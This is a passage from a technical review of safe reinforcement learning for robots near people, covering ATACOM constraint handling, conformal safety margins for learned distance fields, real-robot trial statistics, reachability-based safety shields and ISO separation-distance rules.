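Weights still only approximate a strict ranking. Eleven low-priority constraints with weight 100 will together override one person constraint with weight 1,000 if their gradients all point directly against its gradient and have the same length. This could happen on an arm with 34 constraints. A hierarchical program avoids it by minimising the violation at the highest level first, then holding that result fixed for the levels below. *Control Barrier Functions Solved with Hierarchical Quadratic Programming* (2026) applies this idea to robots in physical contact with people, because ordinary barrier programs treat all safety constraints as equally important.

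Whichever penalty the engineer chooses, the software should log the relaxation at every step, because the safety guarantee applies only while the relaxation is zero (*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*). Squared penalties relax constraints unnecessarily, so a small positive value doesn't prove that the constraints conflict. A separate feasibility check shows whether they do. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) also uses the relaxation during driving as a signal for how cautious the controller should be.

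### A margin for errors in a learned distance

If a learned distance field overestimates distance by 0.1 m, it reduces the real safety margin by 0.1 m. With the constraint k = 0.10 − d, the robot stops its approach when the network outputs 0.10 m, but by then it is touching the person. The controller's own data looks normal because k never becomes positive. The error shows only when another measurement contradicts the network's output, such as a proximity reading of 2 cm or a jump in motor current from a contact.

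The margin δ should therefore be the clearance the engineer wants plus an allowance for the network's error. The allowance only needs to cover overestimates, since underestimates just make the robot more cautious. The average error is a poor guide to the size of the largest overestimates.

Conformal prediction, a standard statistical method, turns errors on held-out data into an allowance with a known risk:

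1. Record n runs that played no part in training, and measure the true distances as well.
2. For each run, note the largest overestimate across all query points and time steps.
3. Sort these n values from smallest to largest.
4. For an accepted risk ε, take the value at position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

If the next run comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones, its largest overestimate is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sorted order, so the chance that it exceeds the allowance is at most ε. With 199 runs and a risk of 5%, the allowance is the 190th smallest value. If this is 0.03 m and the engineer wants a clearance of 0.05 m, the margin is 0.08 m, plus any extra distance for the robot's own errors. A risk of 1% requires at least 99 runs, and with exactly 99 the allowance is the largest recorded value.

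The method has to count runs rather than images, because consecutive images are nearly identical, and ten thousand frames of one person reaching for an orange are much closer to one test than to ten thousand. The engineer should also leave out points far from the body. ReDSDF is designed to overstate distances there, so including those points would inflate the margin without making anyone safer. The engineer should record the runs with the same cameras and tracking software as the finished robot, so that the allowance also covers tracking errors. Liu and colleagues used motion capture in the cup experiment, and an allowance measured with motion capture would be too small for a robot that uses an ordinary camera.

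The risk is an average over all runs, so a 5% risk could mean that the network fails one time in twenty with everybody, or every time with the one visitor in twenty who wears a loose coat. During reinforcement learning, the changing policy also moves the arm to new places, so the next run no longer resembles the recorded ones. The engineer can recalibrate after large policy changes, or choose test points all around the body regardless of where the current policy moves the arm.

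The output of a classifier, such as the one for spilled sweets, has no unit of length, but the same idea applies. Suppose the engineer has 99 held-out examples of failures and accepts missing 5% of them. The fifth-lowest value of k among these examples becomes the new boundary, and the software subtracts it from k everywhere. This doesn't check the slope of k, which the controller also uses, so the engineer needs to compare the slope with measured changes separately.

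### Bad velocity estimates

The drift term needs the speed of everything that moves near the robot. Liu and colleagues measured how much this matters with a simulated point-shaped robot among moving obstacles, using a hand-written policy that headed straight for the target. The robot received the exact velocities, estimates calculated from noisy positions, or no velocities at all. Each success rate comes from 1,000 episodes with ten obstacles that moved in circles:

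| Maximum obstacle speed, relative to the robot's | Exact velocity | Noisy estimate | No velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| 150% | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.24 |

With only two obstacles at the robot's own speed, the rates were 1.00, 0.95 and 0.87, so velocity errors are most harmful when there are many obstacles. Random obstacle movement was easier than circular movement at the two higher speeds. With ten randomly moving obstacles at the robot's speed, the rates were 0.98, 0.83 and 0.45.

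Even with exact velocities, 10% of episodes failed when obstacles moved at the robot's speed. Liu and colleagues attribute these failures to conflicts, in which several constraints were active and no action could avoid a collision. At 150% of the robot's speed, an obstacle can also outrun it. Timeouts count as failures too, so the failure rate isn't a collision rate. At equal speed, episodes averaged 285 steps with exact velocities and 716 with none, which suggests that many of the failures were timeouts.

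The noise in this test was severe. The positions had random errors with a standard deviation of 0.03. If these are in metres and the software estimates velocity from the difference between successive positions at 100 readings per second, the velocity error has a standard deviation of 0.03 × √2/0.01 ≈ 4.2 m/s. Comparing positions 0.1 seconds apart would reduce this to 0.42 m/s, but the estimate would lag by about 0.05 seconds. A filter that also models how people move can reduce both the error and the lag.

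Drift clipping turns some of the noise into a bias because it discards negative drift and keeps positive drift. With an error of 0.42 m/s, a stationary obstacle such as furniture seems to approach at 0.17 m/s on average. The robot needlessly backs away from it, which is easy to spot. A more general check is to predict each gap one step ahead and compare it with the next measurement. If the gap keeps closing faster than predicted, the velocity estimate is too low or late, and the engineer can add the largest observed difference to the drift.

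### A wrong model of the robot

For errors in the robot's own motion, Liu and colleagues derive the bound Lω/λ mentioned earlier from the function V in their safety proof. With unmodelled motion of at most ω and constraint gradients of length at most L, V satisfies

V̇ ≤ −λ‖c‖² + Lω‖c‖

The right-hand side is negative whenever the size of the violation, ‖c‖, is larger than Lω/λ, so a larger violation shrinks until it reaches Lω/λ. The engineer can add Lω/λ, which is 5 mm in the earlier example, to the margin.

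Raising λ tightens the bound only up to a point. In a control step of length Δt, the correction removes a fraction λΔt of the violation. At 50 commands per second, the correction therefore overshoots when λ is above 50 per second and makes the violation grow when λ is above 100 per second. The motors must also be able to carry out the correction, as the theorem assumes.

In an air hockey simulation, Liu and colleagues tested ATACOM with the KUKA arm's modeled speed limits set between 50% and 150% of the real ones. They trained each policy for 3 million steps and repeated this five times. With the correct limits, the arm violated a constraint in 0.1% of training episodes, mainly because of the control rate of 50 commands per second and errors in tracking the commanded motion. Underestimated limits generally led to fewer violations than overestimated ones, but the arm hit the puck more slowly.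 With overestimated limits, ATACOM commanded speeds that the arm couldn't reach, and the tracking controller capped them at the real limit.

Capping each joint's speed separately can be dangerous because it changes the direction of motion. For example, if a constraint k is at its limit and has the gradient (1, 2) with respect to two joints, ATACOM might output the velocities (−1.5, 0.75) rad/s, which keep k constant because −1.5 + 2 × 0.75 = 0. If neither joint can exceed 1 rad/s, the arm moves at (−1, 0.75) instead, and k rises past its limit at 0.5 per second. Slowing both joints by the same factor gives (−1, 0.5) and keeps k constant. However, this works only when the robot can safely slow down, which it can't do while retreating from an approaching person.

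The sign of this fault is that commanded speeds stay above the measured ones. The simplest remedy is to enter speed limits slightly below the real ones, at a small loss of performance. Weak batteries or a heavy load can lower the real limits, so the engineer should measure them under the worst conditions.

### Slow control and delays

At 1 m/s and 50 commands per second, the robot moves 2 cm before the software can react. A step of this length ends 0.4 mm outside the curved boundary from the earlier example. Delay usually causes a larger error. If the camera, tracking software and network together take 0.05 seconds, a hand approaching at 0.5 m/s is 2.5 cm closer than the controller assumes. Adding these 2.5 cm and the 5 mm for disturbances to the earlier margin of 0.08 m gives δ = 0.11 m.

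To check whether a low control rate is causing violations, the engineer can repeat the same simulated run at twice the rate. If the violations shrink markedly, the rate was too low. ATACOM can run faster than the policy. For example, the policy can choose an action 50 times a second while ATACOM recalculates the safe control from that action several hundred times a second, which is also closer to what the safety theorem assumes. If the hardware is too slow for this, lowering β or the top speed helps.

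### Getting stuck

A robot can satisfy every constraint and still not reach its goal. If the target is directly behind an obstacle, ATACOM removes the forward part of the requested motion, leaving nothing to move the robot sideways. In the table and shelf tasks, Liu and colleagues combined ATACOM with a simple rule that always directs the arm toward its goal. The arm got stuck at joint limits and around complicated shapes, and a learned policy worked better. In the navigation task, the simple rule worked better than the learned policy because the other robot kept moving and never blocked the way for long.

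A stuck robot barely moves for several seconds even though the requested action is large. Around fixed furniture, more training or a planner that supplies intermediate goals usually helps. Random actions can also free the robot, as long as they pass through ATACOM like any other action.

Getting stuck is more serious among moving obstacles, because a robot in a corner may soon face the conflict on the rail. Liu and colleagues say that ATACOM doesn't account for long-term safety and suggest limiting a cumulative cost. Günster and colleagues learn a constraint of this kind, though they didn't test it alongside known limits.

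### Tests before deployment

These tests start in software and end on the robot at full speed:

1. Sample many states, including some with a person approaching at the highest expected speed. For each state, check whether any control within the motors' limits satisfies all constraints. *Feasibility Analysis and Constraint Selection in Optimization-Based Controllers* (2025) does this with a linear program that needs no relaxation variables. Count single-constraint failures and conflicts separately.
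2. Measure the errors of every learned constraint on held-out runs with the final sensors, and set the margins.
3. Run the policy in simulation with noisy velocities, added delay, half the control rate and speed limits that are 20% too high. Change one thing at a time, so that the cause of each violation is clear.
4. Force a conflict in simulation by walking a virtual person toward a cornered robot. Confirm that the intended constraint gives way and that the software returns a command within one control step.
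5. Run the real robot slowly with a padded dummy in place of a person and an emergency stop that doesn't depend on the same computer. Log the constraint values, relaxations, virtual controls, and commanded and measured speeds.
6. Raise the speed in stages, and go on to the next stage only if the violations stay within the calculated margins. Repeat the affected tests after any change to the network, camera, tool or load.

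## Evidence from robot arms and mobile robots

The main test of hand-specified and learned constraints working together is a 2023 study by Liu and colleagues using the TIAGo++ robot. They trained the robot in simulation to reach over a table, reach into a shelf and drive across a room, then tried the shelf task on the real robot. In a later project, a real arm improved its air hockey shots through practice, but all of its constraints were hand-specified.

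### Table, shelf and navigation in simulation

In the table and shelf tasks, the robot has to move one of its hands to a given position and orientation. The reward includes a bonus for staying above the table or inside the shelf. A collision ends the episode and carries a 1,000-point penalty. In the navigation task, the TIAGo++ drives to random goals while avoiding the walls and a Fetch robot that never gives way. The later D-ATACOM test uses a similar setup.

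Liu and colleagues compared a policy trained with ATACOM with four alternatives:

- SAC, which learns about safety only from the collision penalty;
- a safety layer, which corrects an action only when it predicts a violation;
- a hand-coded rule that always moves straight toward the goal;
- the same hand-coded rule inside ATACOM.

They chose the learning rates using five runs per setting, then trained each learning method 25 times for 2 million steps per run. They gave the safety layer the same constraint functions as ATACOM instead of letting it learn its own, so the comparison measures how well the two methods enforce constraints but does not measure how well they learn them. SAC had neither the constraint functions nor a model of the robot, so its collisions mostly show how hard the tasks are.

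One safety measure was the number of episodes that ended early because the robot collided with something or exceeded a joint limit. An episode lasts at most 500 steps, so 2 million steps contain 4,000 full episodes, or 40,000 if the policy crashes after 50 steps every time. The count therefore exaggerates differences in the crash rate per episode, but it's a fair measure of the damage done in a fixed amount of training.

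In the two arm tasks, the policy trained with ATACOM performed best, while the hand-coded rule inside ATACOM got stuck. In the navigation task, the ATACOM policy ended closer to its goals than SAC and the safety layer did. It also had far fewer collisions, but it still had some.

The safety layer did much worse in navigation than in the arm tasks. Liu and colleagues explain that it intervenes so late that moving obstacles require a larger safety margin, which makes the goal harder to reach. However, they describe tuning only the learning rates, so a better margin might have narrowed the gap.

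The hand-coded rule inside ATACOM was the best controller in the navigation task because the Fetch never blocked the controlled robot's way for long. This is good evidence for ATACOM as a safety controller, but 2 million steps of reinforcement learning did not improve on a rule that needs no training. Learning was worthwhile in the arm tasks, where the arm has to find a way around fixed obstacles.

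### Reaching into a real shelf

For the real trials, Liu and colleagues placed two objects on the shelves of a bookcase and measured their positions with motion capture. The arm started from a random posture and reached for one object and then the other, with up to 16.67 seconds for each. A reach succeeded if the hand stayed within 10 cm of the object for two seconds. The robot didn't have to grasp anything. The results of 25 trials, with different object positions and starting postures, were:

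| | First object | Second object |
|---|---|---|
| Final error | 3.8 ± 1.0 cm | 4.7 ± 2.4 cm |
| Time | 6.6 ± 1.0 s | 6.5 ± 1.7 s |
| Success rate, as printed | 90% | 90% |
| Collisions | 0 | 0 |

25 trials cannot give a success rate of exactly 90%, since 22 successes make 88% and 23 make 92%. The reported figure may be rounded, or it may combine the results for the two objects, since 45 successes in 50 reaches is exactly 90%. There were no collisions, so the failures must have been reaches in which the hand did not get close enough, or stay close enough, in time.

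Liu and colleagues call the policy 100% safe on the basis of these trials, but 25 trials are too few to establish that. If the robot collides with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of 25 trials without a collision is (1 − p)²⁵. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 0.113

A robot that collides in 11% of trials would still have a one-in-twenty chance of completing all 25 without a collision. At 95% confidence, the trials therefore rule out only collision rates above about 11%. It would take 299 trials without a collision to lower this limit to 1%, and almost 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%. (The 25 trials with a person have the same statistical limit.)

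The true rate may well be much lower, because the safety theorem and the simulations also suggest that collisions are rare. But the calculation applies only to conditions like those in the trials. All 25 trials used the same type of bookcase and motion capture, so they provide little evidence about other furniture or about a robot that relies on its own cameras.

### Learning on a real air hockey arm

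The policy in the shelf trials had finished training, but in their air hockey experiment Liu and colleagues let the policy keep learning on a real KUKA arm, under the 21 hand-written constraints described earlier. Training had to start in simulation because, they estimate, 3 million steps on the real arm would take more than 100 hours. Most of that time would go to resetting the puck after every shot, since the commands alone would take about 17 hours at 50 per second.

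The simulated policy scored with 87% of its shots, but only 12% on the real table. It still hit the puck hard, but small errors in the arm's tracking and the puck's motion sent the shots in the wrong direction. The critic was also wrong about the real table, and training with it would have quickly ruined the policy. Liu and colleagues therefore continued the training in three steps:

1. The arm played 100 episodes with the simulated policy to collect data.
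2. The algorithm trained the critic on these data and left the policy unchanged.
3. SAC then trained both, making its updates between episodes so that the computation did not delay the arm's commands.

They also replaced the critic's squared error with the Huber loss, which grows only linearly for large errors, so that a few bad measurements of the puck would not dominate training. A second robot arm with a vacuum gripper put the puck back. The 3,000 episodes took about 24 hours, or about 29 seconds each.

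After 500 episodes, the policy was worse than at the start, because the critic was still adapting to the real table. The policy then improved and overtook a conventional motion planner from the same group:

| Controller | Shots scored | Average puck speed |
|---|---|---|
| Motion planner | 30% | 1.23 m/s |
| Policy from simulation | 12% | 0.97 m/s |
| Policy after 3,000 real episodes | 71% | 0.97 m/s |

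The air flow on this table is uneven and makes the puck drift more on the right side. The planner did not adjust for this and performed worse there, while the policy learned to compensate. The planner achieved higher puck speeds partly because Liu and colleagues had optimised it for speed, whereas the policy's reward mostly favoured scoring.

Each success rate for the policy comes from 100 shots, so the true rate after training could be from about 61% to 80%. The improvement from 12% is far too large to be chance. But Liu and colleagues describe a single training run on the real arm, so it is unclear how much the outcome would vary if they repeated it.

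They evaluated the policy on 100 shots every 500 episodes, and the largest constraint violation across the six evaluations was close to zero. By the same calculation as for the shelf, 600 shots without a serious violation rule out an average rate of serious violations above 0.5%, which is much stronger evidence than 25 trials. The result is more convincing because the constraints held even while the policy's performance temporarily dropped.

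Liu and colleagues say that the robot stayed safe at every step, but they report violation figures only for the evaluations. They give none for the 3,000 training episodes, in which the policy also tries random actions. ATACOM processes those actions in the same way, so there is no particular reason to expect large violations, but the training figures would have been useful.

The shelf trials used learned distances with a finished policy, while the air hockey arm kept learning under written constraints. Neither experiment had a real robot learn under both kinds of constraint at once. In July 2026, Magliano and colleagues still listed learning from scratch on a real robot as future work, with air hockey as an example.

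### An outside team's results with ATACOM

Almost all the evidence on ATACOM comes from its developers. The July 2026 paper that tested directional constraints isn't independent either, because three of its five authors helped develop the original method.

One partly independent test comes from a competition the developers organised in 2023. *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (Liu, Günster and colleagues, 2024) describes how teams programmed a simulated KUKA arm without full access to the simulator used for evaluation. The organisers had added measurement noise, disturbances to the puck, lapses in puck tracking, and errors in the robot's model.

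A team from the Politecnico di Milano, RL3_polimi, trained its defending player with SAC and ATACOM. The organisers tested each team's defence in 1,000 episodes. An episode cost three penalty points if the mallet left its permitted area, two if a joint exceeded its position limit and one if a joint exceeded its speed limit. Slow computation cost between half a point and two points. Some of the results were:

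| Entry | Main approach in defence | Successful defence | Penalty points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AiRLIHockey | Optimisation during play | 84.5% | 88.5 |
| Air-HocKIT | Reinforcement learning with hand-designed rewards | 79.0% | 165 |
| RL3_polimi | SAC with ATACOM | 61.6% | 1.5 |
| SpaceR | Reinforcement learning with a learned world model | 47.8% | 95 |
| Organisers' ATACOM baseline | Reinforcement learning with ATACOM | 36.1% | 33 |

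RL3_polimi received only 1.5 penalty points in total. Its mallet therefore never left its area and no joint exceeded its position limit, since either violation would have added more than that. At most one of the 1,000 episodes can have included a speed violation. The two teams with better defences had far more penalty points. RL3_polimi, an outside team, got ATACOM to work under imperfect conditions, with fewer violations and a better defence than the organisers' own version.

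The team first used the simpler form of ATACOM, which treats the arm as if it were under velocity control, but the arm kept exceeding its speed limits. The team then struggled to implement the acceleration version and got it working only after restricting the accelerations to a narrow range. The reward also penalized violations, so ATACOM was not the only thing keeping the arm safe.

RL3_polimi used ATACOM for only part of its player. Its defence was safe, but the rule-based controllers it used for hitting and repositioning the puck, without ATACOM, collected 920 and 329 points in the team's own tests of 1,000 episodes. In full games, which combined the controllers, the player collected 196 to 321 points per game in the first round and 44 to 95 in the second. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor first round to a faulty implementation. The organisers considered a player safe enough for the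 real robot at 45 points or fewer, which RL3_polimi achieved in only one of its 11 games.

The team trained on the developers' simulator, and the developers ran the evaluation, so this is not a fully independent replication. It also used only written constraints and a simulated arm. The organisers ran the three best players on the real robots, but RL3_polimi's was not among them.

### One formula for many robots

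ATACOM's developers say it applies to a wide range of robots and tasks. This could mean that one formula works for many robots, that one trained policy can do many tasks, or that a robot stays safe in situations nobody designed it for.

The experiments most strongly support the claim about the formula. The same calculation has controlled the TIAGo++'s arm and wheeled base, the KUKA arm, a planar arm under acceleration control, a drone and a four-legged robot. But an engineer had to provide a model and a set of constraints for each robot, and choose β.

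The real-robot tests in these studies are also less varied than the simulated ones, because they all involve arms. The wheeled base, the drone and the four-legged robot used ATACOM only in simulation. Legged robots are particularly difficult because a foot hitting the ground changes the robot's velocity almost instantly, whereas the safety theorem assumes a model without sudden jumps.

### One policy for many tasks

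In the TIAGo++ experiments, each task had its own policy, and the air hockey policy only learned to hit. Tölle and colleagues came closer to testing a general policy by placing ATACOM behind two existing robot foundation models, π₀ and Octo, after fine-tuning each for its new task.

π₀ controlled a Franka arm that had to put an object, such as a banana or a tennis ball, into a box. The researchers fine-tuned the model on about 300 demonstrations and tested it on three tasks, with up to three obstacles on the table. Spheres covered the important parts of the arm, and ATACOM kept them away from the table and from a box drawn around each obstacle. Software located the obstacles in images from several cameras, but the researchers drew the final boxes themselves to make them reliable. The model ran at 15 steps per second, and ATACOM recalculated the safe motion 60 times per second.

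With ATACOM, the arm always stayed within its constraints. Without it, π₀ frequently hit the table in the easiest task and often knocked over obstacles in the other two. The average success rate was similar with and without ATACOM, but ATACOM raised it in the easiest task because the arm could line up its grasp better when it did not hit the table. Successful runs took 25 seconds on average with ATACOM and 23 without it. The largest difference was in the tennis ball task, which took 30 seconds with ATACOM and 23 without it.

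Octo controlled the KUKA arm in air hockey. Although it had learned from safe demonstrations, it violated the constraints heavily in simulation without ATACOM. Adding ATACOM prevented this and left the success rate about the same. This is useful evidence that an engineer can add known constraints to a large model without retraining it. However, the tests covered only a small part of what the models can do, and Tölle and colleagues list the limited evaluation on general tasks as a weakness.

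### Unfamiliar scenes and robots

ATACOM cannot protect a robot from anything missing from its constraints. The shelf trials varied the positions of the objects, but the constraints already covered the bookcase. If somebody had left a chair in front of it, the constraints would not have covered the chair. According to Tölle and colleagues, how to make safety carry over to other robots, environments and tasks is an open research question.

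*One Filter to Deploy Them All* (Lin, Peng and Bansal, 2024) tests a different method on part of this problem. Its filter is meant to keep a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, from hitting obstacles in places it has never been, whichever controller is steering it. The filter uses a laser scanner and a neural network that predicts how much clearance the robot will keep if it steers as safely as possible from now on.

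To train the network, the researchers generated 1,000 random environments with up to ten round obstacles each. They calculated the correct clearances with the same kind of reachability analysis as the latent safety filter for the bag of sweets. The calculation was feasible because they modeled only the robot's position and heading and treated everything else, such as slipping feet, as a disturbance. On the real robot, the software estimates the size of the disturbance by comparing the last few seconds of motion with this simple model. If the predicted clearance gets too small, the filter changes the speed and turning commands as little as necessary.

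In simulation, Lin and colleagues combined the filter with three route planners and three walking controllers. They also tested it on the real Go1 in narrow corridors, on rough ground, near moving obstacles and with a person deliberately steering toward collisions. They report that the filter kept the robot safe in these settings without retraining.

This flexibility requires a large safety margin. The researchers measured how often the network overestimated the clearance in simulated environments that it had not trained on:

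| Accepted share of larger overestimates | Margin |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.22 m |
| 1% | 0.49 m |
| 0.1% | 0.99 m |

They chose 0.49 m. A walking robot can often stay half a metre away from obstacles, but an arm reaching into a shelf cannot. The percentages also apply only to environments like the simulated ones, and a cluttered home may produce larger errors. The filter worked with several controllers but ran on only one robot. The filter has no information about the legs, so it can't enforce joint limits or prevent a fall.

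The review *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) reports that the use of safety filters for walking robots was still limited, although researchers had begun to train real legged robots under safety constraints. In *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used an optimisation layer that combines strict constraints with softer ones it can relax, to prevent joint collisions, excessive torque and slipping feet. They tested the trained policy on a six-legged robot outdoors, including on stairs and snow-covered slopes.

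Evidence for humanoids is still mostly from simulation. The safety rates for FAITH, for example, all come from a simulated robot.

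## Evidence from robots working near people

Liu and colleagues came closest to testing hand-specified and learned constraints together around a real person in their cup delivery task. They trained the policy in simulation, using joint limits from an engineer and distances from a network they had trained on 10,000 body poses, then ran it on a real TIAGo++ next to a person at a table.

### Training beside a simulated person

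The simulated person replayed about 18,000 recorded motion-capture points and did not react to the robot. If the simulator used one point per control step at 30 steps a second, the recording lasted ten minutes and training repeated it about a hundred times. The robot had 9.2 ± 8.11 collisions over 2 million steps, or roughly one every two hours of simulated motion.

Liu and colleagues report no baseline for this task, but Zhang compares three methods on a similar simulated task, apparently an earlier version. The robot had to put a cup down near a moving person without spilling the water. The averages over ten training runs of 2 million steps were:

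| | SAC | Safety layer | ATACOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions during training | 1,561 | 270.8 | 6.4 |
| Joint-limit violations | 8 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Spills | 4,969.2 | 130.3 | 0 |
| Error to the target | 0.329 | 0.079 | 0.129 |
| Cumulative reward | 1.3 | 1,085 | 903.5 |

With ATACOM, the robot collided about once every three hours, compared with once every four minutes with the safety layer and every 43 seconds with SAC alone. The safety layer brought the cup closer to the target and earned more reward than ATACOM, probably because the target was near the person, where ATACOM slows the arm to avoid collisions.

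When ATACOM did violate a constraint, its worst violations were almost as large as the safety layer's. The largest constraint value during training averaged 0.11 with ATACOM and 0.13 with the safety layer. For a distance constraint in metres, 0.11 means the arm was 11 cm inside its margin. Zhang says that the robot does not actively hit the person, which suggests that the remaining collisions happened when the person moved into the arm. This version of ATACOM also did not compensate for the person's movement.

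An accurate distance field doesn't prevent such collisions by itself. In another of Zhang's simulations, a controller without reinforcement learning used the field to push the arm away from a working person. Even with cautious settings, the robot collided in 27 of 1,000 runs. A version that modelled bodies as spheres collided in 86, and one without avoidance collided in 935.

### Keeping the cup upright

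Zhang's constraints cover the distances to the person, the table and the robot's own body, as well as the joint limits and the ground, but not the tilt of the cup. The policy therefore probably learned to keep the cup upright from the reward, which penalises orientation errors in this group's arm tasks. If so, the zero spills are surprising, because an untrained policy would normally tip the cup a few times. Either the count leaves out early training or the list of constraints omits a tilt limit.

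If tilt is part of the reward, the policy can accept a spill to reach the goal sooner, and the safety theorem doesn't cover spills. A cup that stays upright is then evidence that the policy learned well, not that ATACOM enforced a constraint.

A tilt limit would have been easy to write by hand. If n_z(q) is the vertical component of the cup's axis, which forward kinematics supplies, a limit of 20° is

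k(q) = cos 20° − n_z(q) = 0.94 − n_z(q)

At a tilt of 25°, n_z is 0.91 and k is 0.03, which violates the limit. But this tilt constraint could conflict with the constraint on distance to the person, and the robot should spill cold water rather than hit someone. Leaving tilt in the reward gives the distance constraint priority. With hot coffee, a spill can also injure the person, so the engineer would need a tilt constraint and would have to choose which constraint takes priority.

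A tilt limit also doesn't prevent every spill. If the robot accelerates sideways at 2 m/s², the water's surface tilts by about 12° even in an upright cup.

### Twenty-five trials with a real person

In the real-world test, Liu and colleagues filled the cup with sugar instead of water. Sugar is easier to carry because it can form a heap and doesn't slosh as easily. The robot had no collisions in 25 trials and succeeded in 24 of them (96%). The smallest distance between the robot and the person in each trial averaged 0.185 m.

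The result shows that a policy trained in simulation can work near a real person, and that the learned distance field was good enough for the movements in these trials. It is much weaker evidence of how often the robot would hit someone in ordinary use. As with the shelf, 25 trials without a collision rule out only collision rates above about 11%, and the average of 0.185 m doesn't show how close the robot came in its worst trial.

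Liu and colleagues used motion capture to track the person's pose accurately, so the trials did not test the effect of ordinary camera errors, such as losing sight of a hand behind the robot's arm. They also told the person to ignore the robot and look at a phone. This made the task harder in one respect, since an attentive person would move out of the way, but it also excluded people who reach for the cup, flinch or test how the robot will react.

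In *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* (2023), Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues list ATACOM among the methods that involve no human interaction. They argue that most work on safe robot learning neglects how people and robots influence each other. For example, a person who sees the arm retreat may lean further into its workspace, a reaction that a replayed recording can't reproduce.

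The trials on the real robot had no baseline, so it is also unclear how much ATACOM contributed. If the person's hands rarely crossed the arm's path, a policy without any safety method might also have avoided collisions in most trials. All the learning took place in simulation, so the trials don't show that a robot can explore safely beside a person.

### Stopping before a person can reach the robot

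ATACOM estimates how a person is moving and uses that estimate to steer the arm. A group centered at the Technical University of Munich instead assumes that the person may move in any direction and ensures that the robot can always stop in time.

In Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, the assumed limit is 2 m/s for every joint of the human body, a value from the standard ISO 13855. Their safety shield works as follows:

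1. Every 0.2 seconds, the policy chooses a nearby set of joint angles as its next goal.
2. Every 4 milliseconds, the shield plans a short step toward that goal, followed by braking along the same path to a complete stop.
3. It computes the space that the robot will sweep through before it stops, and all the space that the person could reach in the same time. Both consist of capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends.
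4. If the two spaces don't overlap, the robot takes the step. Otherwise it carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed this check.

The robot starts at rest and always has a checked way to stop, so the guarantee extends from each step to the next. The guarantee holds for untrained policies as well as trained ones, and the shield doesn't need the gradient of a constraint function. One check takes about 0.5 milliseconds on a laptop. Part of the code comes from SaRA, the same group's open-source tool for computing reachable spaces.

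The shield is less restrictive when the robot moves slowly. With the braking limits in this study, a joint moving at 2 rad/s needs about 0.225 seconds to stop, during which the person could cover 0.45 m. At 0.5 rad/s, the joint needs 0.075 seconds, and the person could cover 0.15 m.

Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation with a six-joint arm and a recording of a person who walks up to a table and uses a wrench. They randomised the person's position and starting time. With random goals, SAC without the shield caused a dangerous collision in about 20% of episodes, while the shield prevented all of them. Both versions reached the goal in about 65% of episodes. With the shield, another 10% ended when the person walked into the stationary robot, which the researchers count as a safe collision. The remaining 25% ran out of time, mostly because the person was blocking the way.

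In a second test, the person stood in the arm's shortest path to the goal. The unshielded policy never learned to reach the goal. It collided in almost every episode during the first half of training and in about a quarter of episodes later on. The shielded policy learned to go around the person. Collisions end an episode, so preventing them gave the policy more time to find a detour.

This guarantee is stronger than ATACOM's in that it doesn't rely on an estimate of the person's velocity, but it ensures only that the robot will be stationary at the moment of contact. On the rail between a wall and an approaching person, the shield would stop the robot and the person could walk into it, whereas ATACOM would move the robot away while there was room. The guarantee also depends on the assumed speed limit being correct and on the tracking system measuring the person's joints within a known error.

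### What the industrial standards require

ISO 10218 is the international safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 edition incorporates the rules for robots that share a workspace with people, which ISO first published in 2016 as the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) describes two options from the final draft of the new edition.

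Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot must stop before a person can reach it. Under power and force limiting, it may still be moving when it touches someone, as long as the force, pressure or energy stays below the limit for that part of the body. The limits differ between the first half second of a contact, when the force peaks, and sustained clamping, and also depend on whether the person can move away or is trapped. According to Thumm and colleagues, experiments have found that safe forces can be up to 20 times higher when the person is free to move.

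For speed and separation monitoring, ISO/TS 15066 adds up how far the person and the robot can travel before the robot has stopped. If the robot brakes at a constant rate a, the required distance is

S = v_h(T + v_r/a) + v_r T + v_r²/(2a) + C

Here v_h is the person's speed, v_r is the robot's speed toward the person, T is the system's reaction time, and C is an allowance for measurement errors and for body parts that the sensors detect late. Suppose v_h is 1.6 m/s, T is 0.1 seconds, a is 5 m/s² and C is 0.05 m:

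| Robot speed | Distance the person covers | Distance the robot covers | Required separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.24 m | 0.03 m | 0.32 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.32 m | 0.08 m | 0.45 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.48 m | 0.20 m | 0.73 m |

A robot moving at 1 m/s would react far too late if it started braking only at a fixed distance of 0.10 m from a person. The two approach each other at 2.6 m/s and close that gap in 0.04 seconds, before the robot has begun to react. A fixed threshold of 0.73 m would be safe at 1 m/s, but it would stop a robot moving at 0.25 m/s when the person was still more than twice as far away as necessary.

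ATACOM slows the arm before it reaches the threshold, so it isn't as crude as a fixed stopping distance. But its usual constraint, k = 0.10 − d, doesn't depend on the robot's speed. An engineer could combine the written rule with the learned distance:

k(s) = S(v_r) − d

If the network estimates a distance of 0.60 m and the robot moves at 1 m/s, this constraint has a value of 0.13 and is violated, while the fixed one is at −0.50. The robot would have to slow to about 0.78 m/s. The state must include the robot's speed, so this version suits a robot under acceleration control.

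Under the same assumptions, the required distance never falls below 0.21 m, even for a robot that barely moves. The cup robot's average closest approach of 0.185 m would be too close for this option. The robot would have to react faster, rely on a lower maximum speed for the person, or meet the contact limits instead.

### Allowing gentle contact

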